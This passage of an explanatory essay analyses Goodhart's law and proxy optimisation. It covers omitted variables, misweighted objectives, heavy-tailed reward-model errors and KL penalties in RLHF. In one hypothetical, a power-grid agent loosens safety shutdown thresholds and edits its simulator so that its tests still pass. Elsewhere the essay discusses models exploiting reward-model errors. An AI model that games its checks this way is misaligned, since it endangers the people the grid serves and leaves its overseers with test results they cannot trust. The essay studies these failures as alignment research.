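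Much of the damage comes very late in the optimisation. When the proxy reaches 14, 99% of its maximum, true utility is back at its starting value of 16, so stopping there would do no net harm. Gaining the last 1% of the proxy score lowers true utility to 14.1.

By symmetry, the final utility is 14.1 whichever two variables the designers measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every pair and found an eventual loss each time. If the designers measured three variables, the optimiser would set each of them to 5.77 and the fourth to 0, for a total of 17.3, which is below the ideal of 20 but better than the start, even though one of the goods is gone entirely. If they measured only one, the total would be 10. In this example, the same start can lead to a gain or a loss, depending on how many goods the proxy leaves out.

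### Theorem 2: how low can utility go?

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of true utility *u*, however low, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "*u*-costly" if it is guaranteed to bring true utility down to *u* or below in the long run.

Their condition is that, for every *u*, the set of feasible states (*C* ≤ 0) with a true utility of at least *u* must be compact, which means that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The set always includes its edges because *U* and *C* are continuous, so the condition only needs to rule out stretching to infinity. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than *u*. The condition doesn't include the lower bounds.

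By the theorem, the condition holds if and only if, for every level *u*, every subset proxy and every omitted variable *k*, there is a threshold such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever the lower bound of *k* is below it.

We can prove that compactness leads to the loss by considering the set of feasible states with a utility of at least *u*. If the set is empty, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, because it is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. If the bound on *k* is low enough, we can start from that state, lower *k* a little and use the freed budget to raise a measured variable, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The new state has a higher proxy score, so the best feasible proxy score is higher than that of any state in the set. A process that approaches the best score must therefore eventually leave the set.

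Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some *u*, so that it stretches to infinity, a loss is no longer guaranteed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to construct a proxy and a route along which the proxy score climbs towards its maximum while true utility keeps returning to *u* or higher.

Another of Neth's examples satisfies the condition. True utility is *x* + *y*, where *x* might be happiness and *y* beauty, and the feasible states are those with

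2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The proxy is *x* alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. If the lower bound on *y* is 0, then 2ʸ is at least 1, so 2ˣ can reach 19, and *x* and true utility both end at about 4.25. If the bound is −10, *x* ends at about 4.32 and true utility at about −5.7. If the bound is −100, *x* is still about 4.32, but true utility is about −95.7. Lowering the bound from 0 to −100 therefore raises happiness by about 0.07 and reduces beauty by 100, but the proxy includes only the change in happiness.

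Compactness fails in the example where true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, because people can keep giving up *x* for *y* without falling below a given level of utility. Lowering the bound on *x* even improves the outcome. If *x* can fall to −100, *y* can rise to 105, and true utility is 110, compared with 10 when *x* = 0 and *y* = 5.

The difference is whether each good becomes less worthwhile as there is more of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a variable's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra cost. They prove that compactness holds if the sensitivity of each variable never rises as the variable grows and eventually falls towards zero. The proof also assumes that *U* and *C* are sums of separate contributions from each variable, and that the cost of a further unit never drops below some positive amount. Sensitivity falls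 when people value additional units less, when additional units cost more, or both. In the *x* + 2*y* example, neither happens, so the sensitivities stay at 1 and 2.

The content feed is a good illustration of overoptimisation, but it fits Theorem 2 less well than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. They attribute its losses to the theorem, which requires the cost to keep falling as an omitted variable drops. The feed's cost uses squares, so values of −3 and 3 have the same cost. If the bounds on diversity and well-being were lowered below 0, the optimiser would still leave both at 0 and true utility would still end at 14.1, so the example doesn't show a loss without limit.

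### Two objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy does harm. Theorem 2 predicts a loss only if the lower bound of an omitted variable is low enough, and it may not be in a given situation.

In his example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and lower bounds of 0, the compactness condition holds and the optimiser always ends at a true utility of about 4.25. This is a loss from a start at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4. The second case is still a gain because the lower bound on *y* stops the optimiser from giving up any more beauty.

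From either starting point, stopping early is better than optimising fully. Suppose the optimiser raises *x* as far as it can without lowering *y*, before trading *y* away. From (2, 2), true utility rises from 4 to 6 when *x* reaches 4, then falls to 4.25. Full optimisation is therefore better than doing nothing, but people would have gained eight times as much if the optimiser had stopped when the spare budget ran out. From (3, 3), true utility rises to about 6.58, close to the feasible maximum of about 6.64, then falls to 4.25.

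The bounds also limit what "arbitrarily low" can mean. In any particular world, the lower bounds are fixed, so true utility can't be lower than its value with every variable at its bound. The theorem covers a series of worlds with lower and lower bounds, and shows that for any level of utility, optimisation leads below that level in some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave out the bounds when they write that the optimiser's states will be unboundedly undesirable in the limit. For real variables, the bounds are often easy to identify. A feed can't be less diverse than one item repeated for ever, so the practical question is how bad a completely repetitive feed would be.

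Neth also objects that compactness is too strong a condition, because it rules out any true utility with a floor. Suppose that no state has a utility below zero. Then every feasible state has a utility of at least zero, so the condition requires the set of all feasible states to be compact. But this set is unbounded, because lowering a variable never makes a feasible state infeasible. The condition therefore fails, and Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee a loss.

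Yet a floor on utility doesn't prevent a worse outcome. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which stays between 0 and 1 and ranks all the states in the same order. The optimiser's objective still depends only on *x*, so if it starts at (3, 3), it still ends in a state that people like less. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, which is a reason to prefer functions with a floor and a ceiling. A condition that excludes such bounded functions would leave out many of the cases that matter.

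### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

As an alternative, Neth keeps Theorem 1 and looks for a better reason to think it's bad for all the omitted variables to be at their lower bounds. He proposes two conditions.

Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted variable is above its lower bound. When it holds, the optimiser's final state can't be one of the best, because by Theorem 1 every omitted variable in that state is at its lower bound. In the happiness and beauty example, the best state has both variables at about 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds and the proxy leads to a worse state. In the *x* + 2*y* example, the best state has the omitted variable at 0, so Minimal Balance fails and the proxy does no harm.

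Minimal Balance is a modest requirement that depends only on which states are best, so it applies equally to utilities with a floor. It is logically independent of compactness. The sigmoid example satisfies Minimal Balance without compactness. In another of Neth's examples, compactness holds but Minimal Balance fails, because increasing the omitted variable takes so many resources that the ideal state contains none of it. To make the condition plausible, Neth compares the variables to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A fair bargain would rarely leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing.

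An outcome can fall short of the best and still be better than the starting state. For example, people starting at (2, 2) gain from optimising the proxy even though Minimal Balance holds. Neth therefore offers a stronger condition, Actual Balance, which refers to the starting state. It holds if some omitted variable starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that variable at its lower bound is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, optimising the proxy drives the variable to that bound, so it must eventually leave people worse off than they were.

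Actual Balance matches the outcomes in both cases. It holds at (3, 3), because true utility there is 6 and no state with *y* = 0 has more than 4.25. At (2, 2), true utility is only 4, so the condition fails.

Neth's example is a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for research success. At first, more papers may mean more success, even if each paper is slightly less significant. But if the department pursues the number alone, it floods journals with variations on the same paper. Under Actual Balance, no number of papers with minimal significance could be as good as the department's present output, which seems right.

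Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the content feed, the optimiser lowers true utility from 16 to 14.1, even though Actual Balance fails. If well-being alone were at 0, the other three variables could each be 5.77, for a total of 17.3, which is better than the start. The same is true of diversity. Neither omitted variable is important enough by itself to satisfy the condition, but losing both does harm. A slightly weaker condition, which is still sufficient for harm, covers this case by requiring only that the starting state be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted variables are at their bounds together. In the feed, the best of these states has a utility of 14.1, which is below 16, so the weaker condition holds.

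The conclusion now depends mostly on a judgement about values. Theorem 1 shows where the omitted variables end up, and the balance conditions assume that this would be bad. For some variables, this is easy to accept. If a proxy omits whether the passengers survive, a shorter trip to the airport can't make up for their deaths. But people might reasonably disagree that the taste of a cheap diet makes the whole outcome worse, especially if they were hungry before.

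### How much is lost

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of the state where the proxy is highest. A negative actual loss means people gained from optimising the proxy. The ideal loss is always at least as large as the actual loss, since the starting state can't be better than the best feasible state. The table gives both losses for the examples above, to one decimal place.

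| Example | Start | End | Best feasible | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty, from (3, 3) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Happiness and beauty, from (2, 2) | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Content feed, from (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16.0 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

Ideal loss is the most utility people should give up for a better objective. Measuring beauty or working out how much it matters takes effort, and so does trying to maximise true utility directly. In the happiness and beauty example, this effort is worthwhile if it uses up no more than 2.4 units of utility. Otherwise people do better by optimising the proxy, or by not optimising at all if the actual loss is positive.

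These measures assume that the proxy has a single best state. If several states tie, their true utilities may differ, and Neth suggests using the lowest for a worst-case analysis. Both measures describe the outcome when optimisation ends, and Theorem 1 doesn't specify how long it takes to get there. An optimiser with little time or power might stop while optimising the proxy was still beneficial, as it was in the feed example until the proxy reached 10.

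### What if an omitted good is useful?

All these results about harm rely on Theorem 1, which assumes that every good competes for one budget. This is a strong assumption, because it means that lowering any omitted variable, from any level, frees resources that can raise any measured variable. Economists make a similar assumption in some models of pay for several tasks, where effort on one task leaves less for the others. But some goods draw on separate resources, and others help produce what the proxy measures.

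Suppose a platform has 10 units of effort to divide between promotion and the quality of its content. Let *y* be the effort it puts into quality, so 10 − *y* goes to promotion. The proxy is *m*, how much people use the platform, and true utility is *m* + 2*y*, since people value quality for its own sake. If quality doesn't affect use, then *m* = 10 − *y*. The optimiser puts everything into promotion, as Theorem 1 predicts, so *m* and true utility are both 10. If the platform started at *y* = 1, where true utility is 11, this leaves people worse off.

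Now suppose that quality also attracts users, with diminishing returns:

*m* = 10 − *y* + 4√*y*

This has the same form as the earlier example with 4√*y*, so the optimiser stops at *y* = 4, where *m* is 14 and true utility is 22. People gain a lot compared with the starting point of *y* = 1, where true utility is 15, even though the objective still omits quality. The proof of Theorem 1 fails here at its first step, because lowering *y* from 4 reduces the highest feasible *m* instead of freeing budget for it.

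A useful good isn't completely safe, though. The optimiser supplies quality only to the extent that quality increases use, and people want more of it than that. If the platform starts with *y* at 9, the optimiser lowers true utility from 31 to 22, which turns an excellent platform into a mediocre one even though *y* stays above its lower bound.

Experiments on real platforms suggest that some omitted goods do work like this. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected evidence from public reports and a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. In one YouTube experiment, more diverse recommendations on the home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. Diversity is one of the goods that compete with revenue and engagement in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's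 example, but in this experiment it increased use of the platform, at least at the levels tested.

Whether higher quality increases or reduces activity can depend on how long the platform waits before it measures. Sigerson and colleagues describe another YouTube experiment, which lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people had watched 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them), but after two years they were less active than other users. An optimiser would therefore have reason to remove those terms if it maximised activity over one month, but to keep them if it maximised activity over two years.

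*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) similarly reports that many practitioners had found that higher quality scores went with lower engagement, but that they generally believed several kinds of quality measure made users more likely to stay in the long term. Most platforms give quality substantial weight in their rankings, even though this seems to reduce engagement somewhat in the short run. So even a platform that cares only about its own long-term use has some reason not to let quality fall to the minimum.

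These cases may be unusual. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run, and that published work exaggerates the number of reversals because they are interesting. The experts named quality as one area where reversals are more common. The experiments also measured activity, so they show that quality can help a platform keep its users, but not that users get as much quality, diversity or well-being as they would like.

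An objective can also reward harmful things along with useful ones. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled creators who compete for recommendations on a platform that maximises engagement. Creators can raise engagement by improving their content or by adding tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike but which take less effort for the same gain in engagement. Users ignore any item that would leave them worse off than not using the platform, so an item with many tricks also needs enough quality to make up for them. In the model, higher-quality content typically contains more tricks, and Immorlica and colleagues found the same correlation in Twitter data.

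So quality doesn't fall to its lower bound in this model, even though the platform's objective rewards it only indirectly. But users may still be worse off than if the platform had recommended acceptable items at random, because tricks offset much of the benefit of quality. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, quality and freedom from clickbait are both omitted goods, but quality supports engagement while freedom from clickbait competes with it. Because users can leave, their utility can't fall below what their next-best option would give them.

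*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) shows that a platform may not be able to tell from engagement figures alone which of these situations it is in. The paper compares two ranges of content a platform might offer. In one, the items that hold users longer are also better for them, so maximising engagement also maximises their utility. In the other, the items that hold users longer are worse for them. The platform would see engagement rise steadily as it moved along either range.

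## What if the objective covers everything but contains errors?

A proxy can include every variable that true utility depends on and still fail. Neth points out that it may combine those variables in a simpler way. Suppose *x* and *y* share a budget of 10 and true utility is √*x* + √*y*, so people want some of each. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a true utility of 4.47. A designer might approximate this with the proxy *x* + 1.01*y*, which weights the two variables almost equally. The optimiser still puts the whole budget into *y*, because each unit of *y* adds slightly more to the score than a unit of *x*. True utility is then 3.16, the same as if the proxy had omitted *x*.

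Giving a good the wrong weight often does much less damage than omitting it. In the content feed, true utility was the sum of four goods whose squares couldn't add up to more than 100. If a proxy gives revenue twice the weight of each of the other three, the optimiser sets revenue to 7.56 and the others to 3.78. True utility is then 18.9, close to the ideal of 20 and better than the 17.3 that came from omitting one good. The designers would have to overweight revenue about fourfold before people ended up worse off than at the start, where true utility was 16.

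The harm therefore depends on the size of the error and the shape of the feasible set. Some researchers study the worst error that a test could fail to detect, while others treat errors as random and calculate the average outcome.

### The worst error that passes a test

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent and deploy it only if its value function is similar enough to true utility. The agent then optimises the world for its own value function, which serves as the proxy.

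They define an optimiser as a rule that starts with a probability for every state and shifts probability towards states that score well on the proxy. The size of the shift depends on the optimiser's power, *k*. At *k* = 0 nothing changes. As *k* rises, the average proxy score never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states with scores at or very near the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(*k* × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

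A proxy is "catastrophic" if every optimiser, from every starting distribution, eventually brings average true utility down to the lowest value it has in any state. In a partial version of the definition, average true utility only has to fall eventually to some chosen level or below. Under either definition, a proxy doesn't qualify if even one optimiser ends somewhere better, though all the others may lead to disaster.

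In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, and people rate each one between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best). The test limits the proportion of states on which the proxy and true utility differ. If people rate no state at exactly 1, and don't rate all states equally, a single wrong rating is enough for catastrophe. If the proxy rates the state that people like least at 1 and is correct everywhere else, that state has the highest proxy score, so any optimiser that maximises the proxy ends there. The test can exclude this proxy only by allowing no errors.

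Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches at a junction, where two trains are arriving.

| Setting of the switches | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but a strong optimiser still crashes the trains. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy that is wrong about only one has an error rate just under one in a million. To exclude such a proxy, the researchers would have to get every setting right.

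The requirement is looser if people give some states a perfect rating of 1, because the proxy can't rate anything higher. To be catastrophic, the proxy must then also rate every perfect state below 1. If there are 1,000 perfect states and people use at least three different ratings, that takes 1,001 errors. But a proxy can be dangerous without meeting the definition of catastrophic. If people rated the first setting in the table at 1, the proxy's single error would create a tie between the best state and the crash. An optimiser that picked between them at random would cause a crash half the time.

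The theorems describe unlimited optimising power, but a proxy that fails in that limit can look excellent under weaker optimisation. Suppose people's ratings of the million settings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the proxy is right about all of them except one crash, which it rates at 1. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with every setting equally likely raises average true utility from 0.45 to 0.87 by *k* = 50. The average then falls to 0.31 at *k* = 100 and 0.002 at *k* = 150.

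The test in these theorems also counts errors without regard to their size. A limit on size would be much more useful. If the proxy is within 0.05 of true utility in every state, the state with the highest proxy score has a true utility at most 0.1 below the best possible. Its true utility is at most 0.05 below its proxy score, which is at least as high as the proxy score of the truly best state. The best state's proxy score is in turn at most 0.05 below its true utility. But the limit must hold in every state, and researchers can't establish that by testing a sample.

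### Spikes and wrong trade-offs

The problem is worse when states vary continuously. In the second version of the model, a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and neither true utility nor the proxy can jump. A proxy passes the test if it differs from true utility by more than some tolerance in only a small proportion of sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass however small the tolerance and proportion are, as long as neither is zero.

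Such a proxy can be built by copying true utility and adding a thin spike at the state people like least, so that the proxy reaches its maximum there. A few adjustments elsewhere, such as slightly lowering the true peak, make the spike the only highest point. A thinner spike will pass a stricter test. With one variable and a spike 0.001 wide, a test of 1,000 random states misses the spike about 37% of the time. Checking the worst state doesn't help much, because the proxy could be correct at that state and have its spike right next to it.

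The third version is closest to the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Here training guarantees that the proxy, like true utility, rises whenever one good rises and the others stay the same. The proxy can be wrong only about how much of one good is worth giving up for another. An optimiser therefore ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no good can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible set is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the frontier state people like least. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant where both the number of meals and customer satisfaction matter. Some proxies that rise with both are still highest when the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

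The content feed shows how this can happen. Suppose the proxy is the square of revenue plus half the squares of the other three goods. It rises with well-being, but moving budget from well-being to revenue always raises it more. The optimiser sets revenue to 10 and everything else to 0, for a true utility of 10, just as when the proxy measured revenue alone. In the worst case, including all four goods is no better than including one. Including them does ensure that an optimiser with this kind of proxy would never leave all four at 0. For this reason the least-liked frontier state is rarely the worst state overall, and Cross and colleagues regard the exceptions as unnatural.

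These results show that a terrible proxy can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned with people's values if the test is strict. It would be odd for training to produce a function that agrees with people almost everywhere but peaks at the state they like least. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but that doesn't by itself determine the probability of learning such a proxy. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make a given function's probability almost as large or as small as one likes.

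One plausible error is to reward a state that is useful only as a step towards a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can pass through such a state to reach a goal with a large reward, *M*, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is right everywhere except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of *M*/20. Suppose *M* is 1,000 and each visit to the goal is followed by 99 steps with no reward. Pursuing the goal then earns at most 10 per step on average, while staying in the intermediate state earns 50, so the optimiser stays there for ever and never reaches the goal.

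### How much must a designer specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. The paper studies "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them.

Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent with an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be much worse, because such an agent might rearrange the whole world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic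 if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability *s* and attainable with probability *a*, independently of all the others. The agent knows which outcomes are attainable and chooses the one that the proxy ranks highest. If its choice is to be safe with probability at least *v*, where *v* is greater than *s*, the proxy must contain at least

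(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

bits of information about the designer's preferences. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/*a* is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes are attainable, so the proxy must also rank plenty of alternatives correctly. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a billion is attainable and *v* is a half, the bracket is about 4 bits. The total is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

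Half a gigabyte of information about preferences may be possible to collect, but Marklund and colleagues think that real tasks would need far more. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. In another example, an agent manages a power grid under a proxy that rewards few outages and success in simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could rule out this failure after noticing it, but couldn't list every such failure in advance.

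The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, though. Making safe outcomes a thousand times rarer adds only about 5 bits to the bracket in the example above. To reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of ten trillion. That is conceivable if nearly all possible records are gibberish, but the conclusion then depends heavily on treating each record separately. In the simplest case, learning that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about an almost identical one.

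Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar, equally good outcomes. They argue that the number of alternatives stays just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability varied independently within a group, a group of a billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, would contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time. The factor of a billion would then shrink to about 1.6. So the requirement is enormous only if the agent usually can't reach any outcome in a given safe group, which seems less plausible the more capable the agent is.

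Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem about weaker agents, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty for moving away from the harmless baseline and vary the strength of the optimisation relative to that penalty. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the baseline. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This fits the railway with 20 switches, where the flawed proxy was useful at *k* = 50 and disastrous at *k* = 150. But this theorem too proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. A designer can't use it to work out which proxy to use or when to stop, and the improvement could be tiny. Some proposed designs deliberately limit optimisation pressure. Quantilisers, for example, choose at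 random from the highest-scoring actions.

### Random errors with light and heavy tails

In the usual model of typical errors, the proxy is true utility plus independent noise. This model underlies the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. When true utility and noise are both standard normal, as in the earlier example, the average true utility at any proxy score is half that score.

True utility keeps its share of a high score because extreme values of a normal variable are so rare. A total of 20 could come from two contributions of 10 or from a single contribution of 20. The probability density of a standard normal variable is proportional to e^(−*x*²/2), so the even split is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. By a formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, true utility makes up only a fifth of a very high score if the error's standard deviation is twice that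 of true utility. True utility still rises without limit, but more slowly.

With heavy-tailed variables, by contrast, a large total usually comes from one large contribution. If the density falls as 1/*x*⁴, one contribution of 20 alongside an ordinary value of about 1 is hundreds of times as likely as two contributions of 10. If the error has a heavy tail and true utility doesn't, the large contribution is almost always the error. States with enormous proxy scores then have about the same true utility as states picked at random.

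Suppose students' abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An exam measures ability perfectly, except that a clerical error adds 500 marks to one script in 100,000. A university admits everyone whose mark exceeds some threshold.

| Mark needed for admission | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| 70 | 73.7 |
| 80 | 82.6 |
| 90 | 82.1 |
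| 100 | 51.4 |
| 150 | 50.0 |

Up to a threshold of about 80, stricter selection brings in better students. By 100, genuine high scorers are so rare that most of those admitted are there through clerical errors, and their abilities are average. (In this example the errors have a maximum size, so a threshold above 550 would start to select for ability again. With a truly heavy tail, there are always larger errors.)

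Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of true utility and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of true utility, average true utility returns to its unselected level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and true utility has no upper limit, average true utility rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but it is much milder than what Cross and colleagues mean by catastrophe, since people end up no worse off than without selection.

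Selection with an independent error can't make average true utility lower than it would be without selection. A state with higher true utility needs a smaller error to pass a given threshold, so it is always at least as likely to pass. The error becomes extreme while true utility returns to ordinary levels, whereas in the budget model neglected goods fall to their lower bounds.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates how soon the decline sets in. It assumes that true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. For fairly accurate proxies, selection then becomes counterproductive once the selected fraction falls below roughly the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of true utility. By this rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with true utility is safe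 for choosing the top 14% of candidates, but not a smaller group. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule doesn't apply to normal errors, because selection then keeps helping indefinitely. It is also too strict when true utility has a heavy tail. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, true utility has a power-law tail that is thinner than the error's, and the ratio of standard deviations is 1 to 256. The decline starts only at about the top one in four million. If true utility has the heavier tail, the proxy tracks it very well at the extreme, because an enormous score then nearly always comes from enormous true utility.

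### The tails of real reward models

Whether errors are heavy-tailed matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. They hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward model's errors very much.

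Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an answer from the original model has an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. Another model could behave identically, except that one in 100,000 of its answers has an error above a million. Its average reward would be at least 10 higher, but its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.0003. If the chance were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10. With heavy tails, a model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful. Training might not find such a model, since there are many other ways to score highly.

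They then examined the tails of the score distributions for two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text were both roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic starting point than Llama's text.

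Because random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for the sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and produce a KL divergence of more than 13. If the reward were heavy-tailed, an optimiser could gain much more reward with much less divergence.

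This is decent evidence that those two models had light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the reward rather than that of the error. Kwa and colleagues think that light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because otherwise two heavy tails would have to cancel out. They also warn that later sources of reward might differ. For instance, an agent that trades shares should care about its profits, and financial returns are known to have heavy tails. Capping its reward would remove the tail, but then the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

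### When errors depend on true utility

If a reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of answer quality, optimising for its score should never make answers worse. But experiments have found that quality falls after enough optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

Even a mild-looking dependence between the error and true utility can stop optimisation from improving the outcome. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when true utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is exact for the best and worst states. But a proxy score of 10 almost always comes from a state in the middle range with a large error, because an error that large is far more common than a true utility of 10. As the proxy score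 rises, average true utility therefore levels off. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because states near the top of the middle range need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score. If the error had been just as large in every state, average true utility would have risen without limit, so making the proxy more accurate at the extremes made the outcome worse.

If large errors tend to accompany low true utility, optimisation can do active harm. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for normal variables, the share of a very high proxy score that comes from true utility is

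(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of true utility, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is the covariance between them. They assume that true utility varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. But take *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, with a correlation of −0.8, so that *c* = −1.6. The share is then −1/3, and each extra point on the proxy goes with a loss of a third of a point in true utility. No heavy tail is involved. A student with limited time is in a similar position, because hours spent on exam tricks raise the mark but leave fewer hours for understanding the subject. The shared budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can create the same kind of dependence.

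Heavy-tailed errors can do even more harm when they also depend on true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which true utility has no lower limit. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true utility, so someone who checked only those two figures would find the proxy equally reliable everywhere. But the error's tail is slightly thicker for worse states, so the highest proxy scores come mainly from very bad states, and average true utility falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

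A thicker tail isn't always more dangerous, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors coincide with low true utility, and very strict selection drives true utility to its minimum of zero. True utility falls faster there when the power-law tail is thinner.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose objective included everything relevant but had one number wrong. At each step, the system shows a user an item and adjusts the next one according to whether the user asks for more or less of some quality. The user's taste gradually drifts towards what the system has already shown. This proxy uses the right formula for satisfaction, but overestimates tenfold how firmly users hold to their original taste. They tried 100,000 settings for how quickly the system adjusts, and the correlation between the proxy and true satisfaction was 0.8. The highest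 true satisfaction at any setting was 56,539. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986.

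## Does a larger number of dimensions make it worse?

A content feed with four goods is easy to reason about, but a realistic description of a city or a company needs thousands of variables. Adding variables can make hard optimisation more dangerous, but their number often matters less than how they are connected and how the optimiser searches.

### The chance that something important is missing

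Suppose each variable an objective omits independently has a 1% chance of mattering a great deal to people. With 10 omitted variables, the chance that at least one matters this much is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

This argument needs no assumptions about the optimiser, but it also doesn't show that the important variable will move. The number of variables also depends partly on how finely someone describes the world. A half-hour trip to the airport has one average speed, or 1,800 speeds if someone records the speed every second, and the extra records don't make the trip more dangerous. The count should include only the separate things that people care about.

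### How far do correlated variables move?

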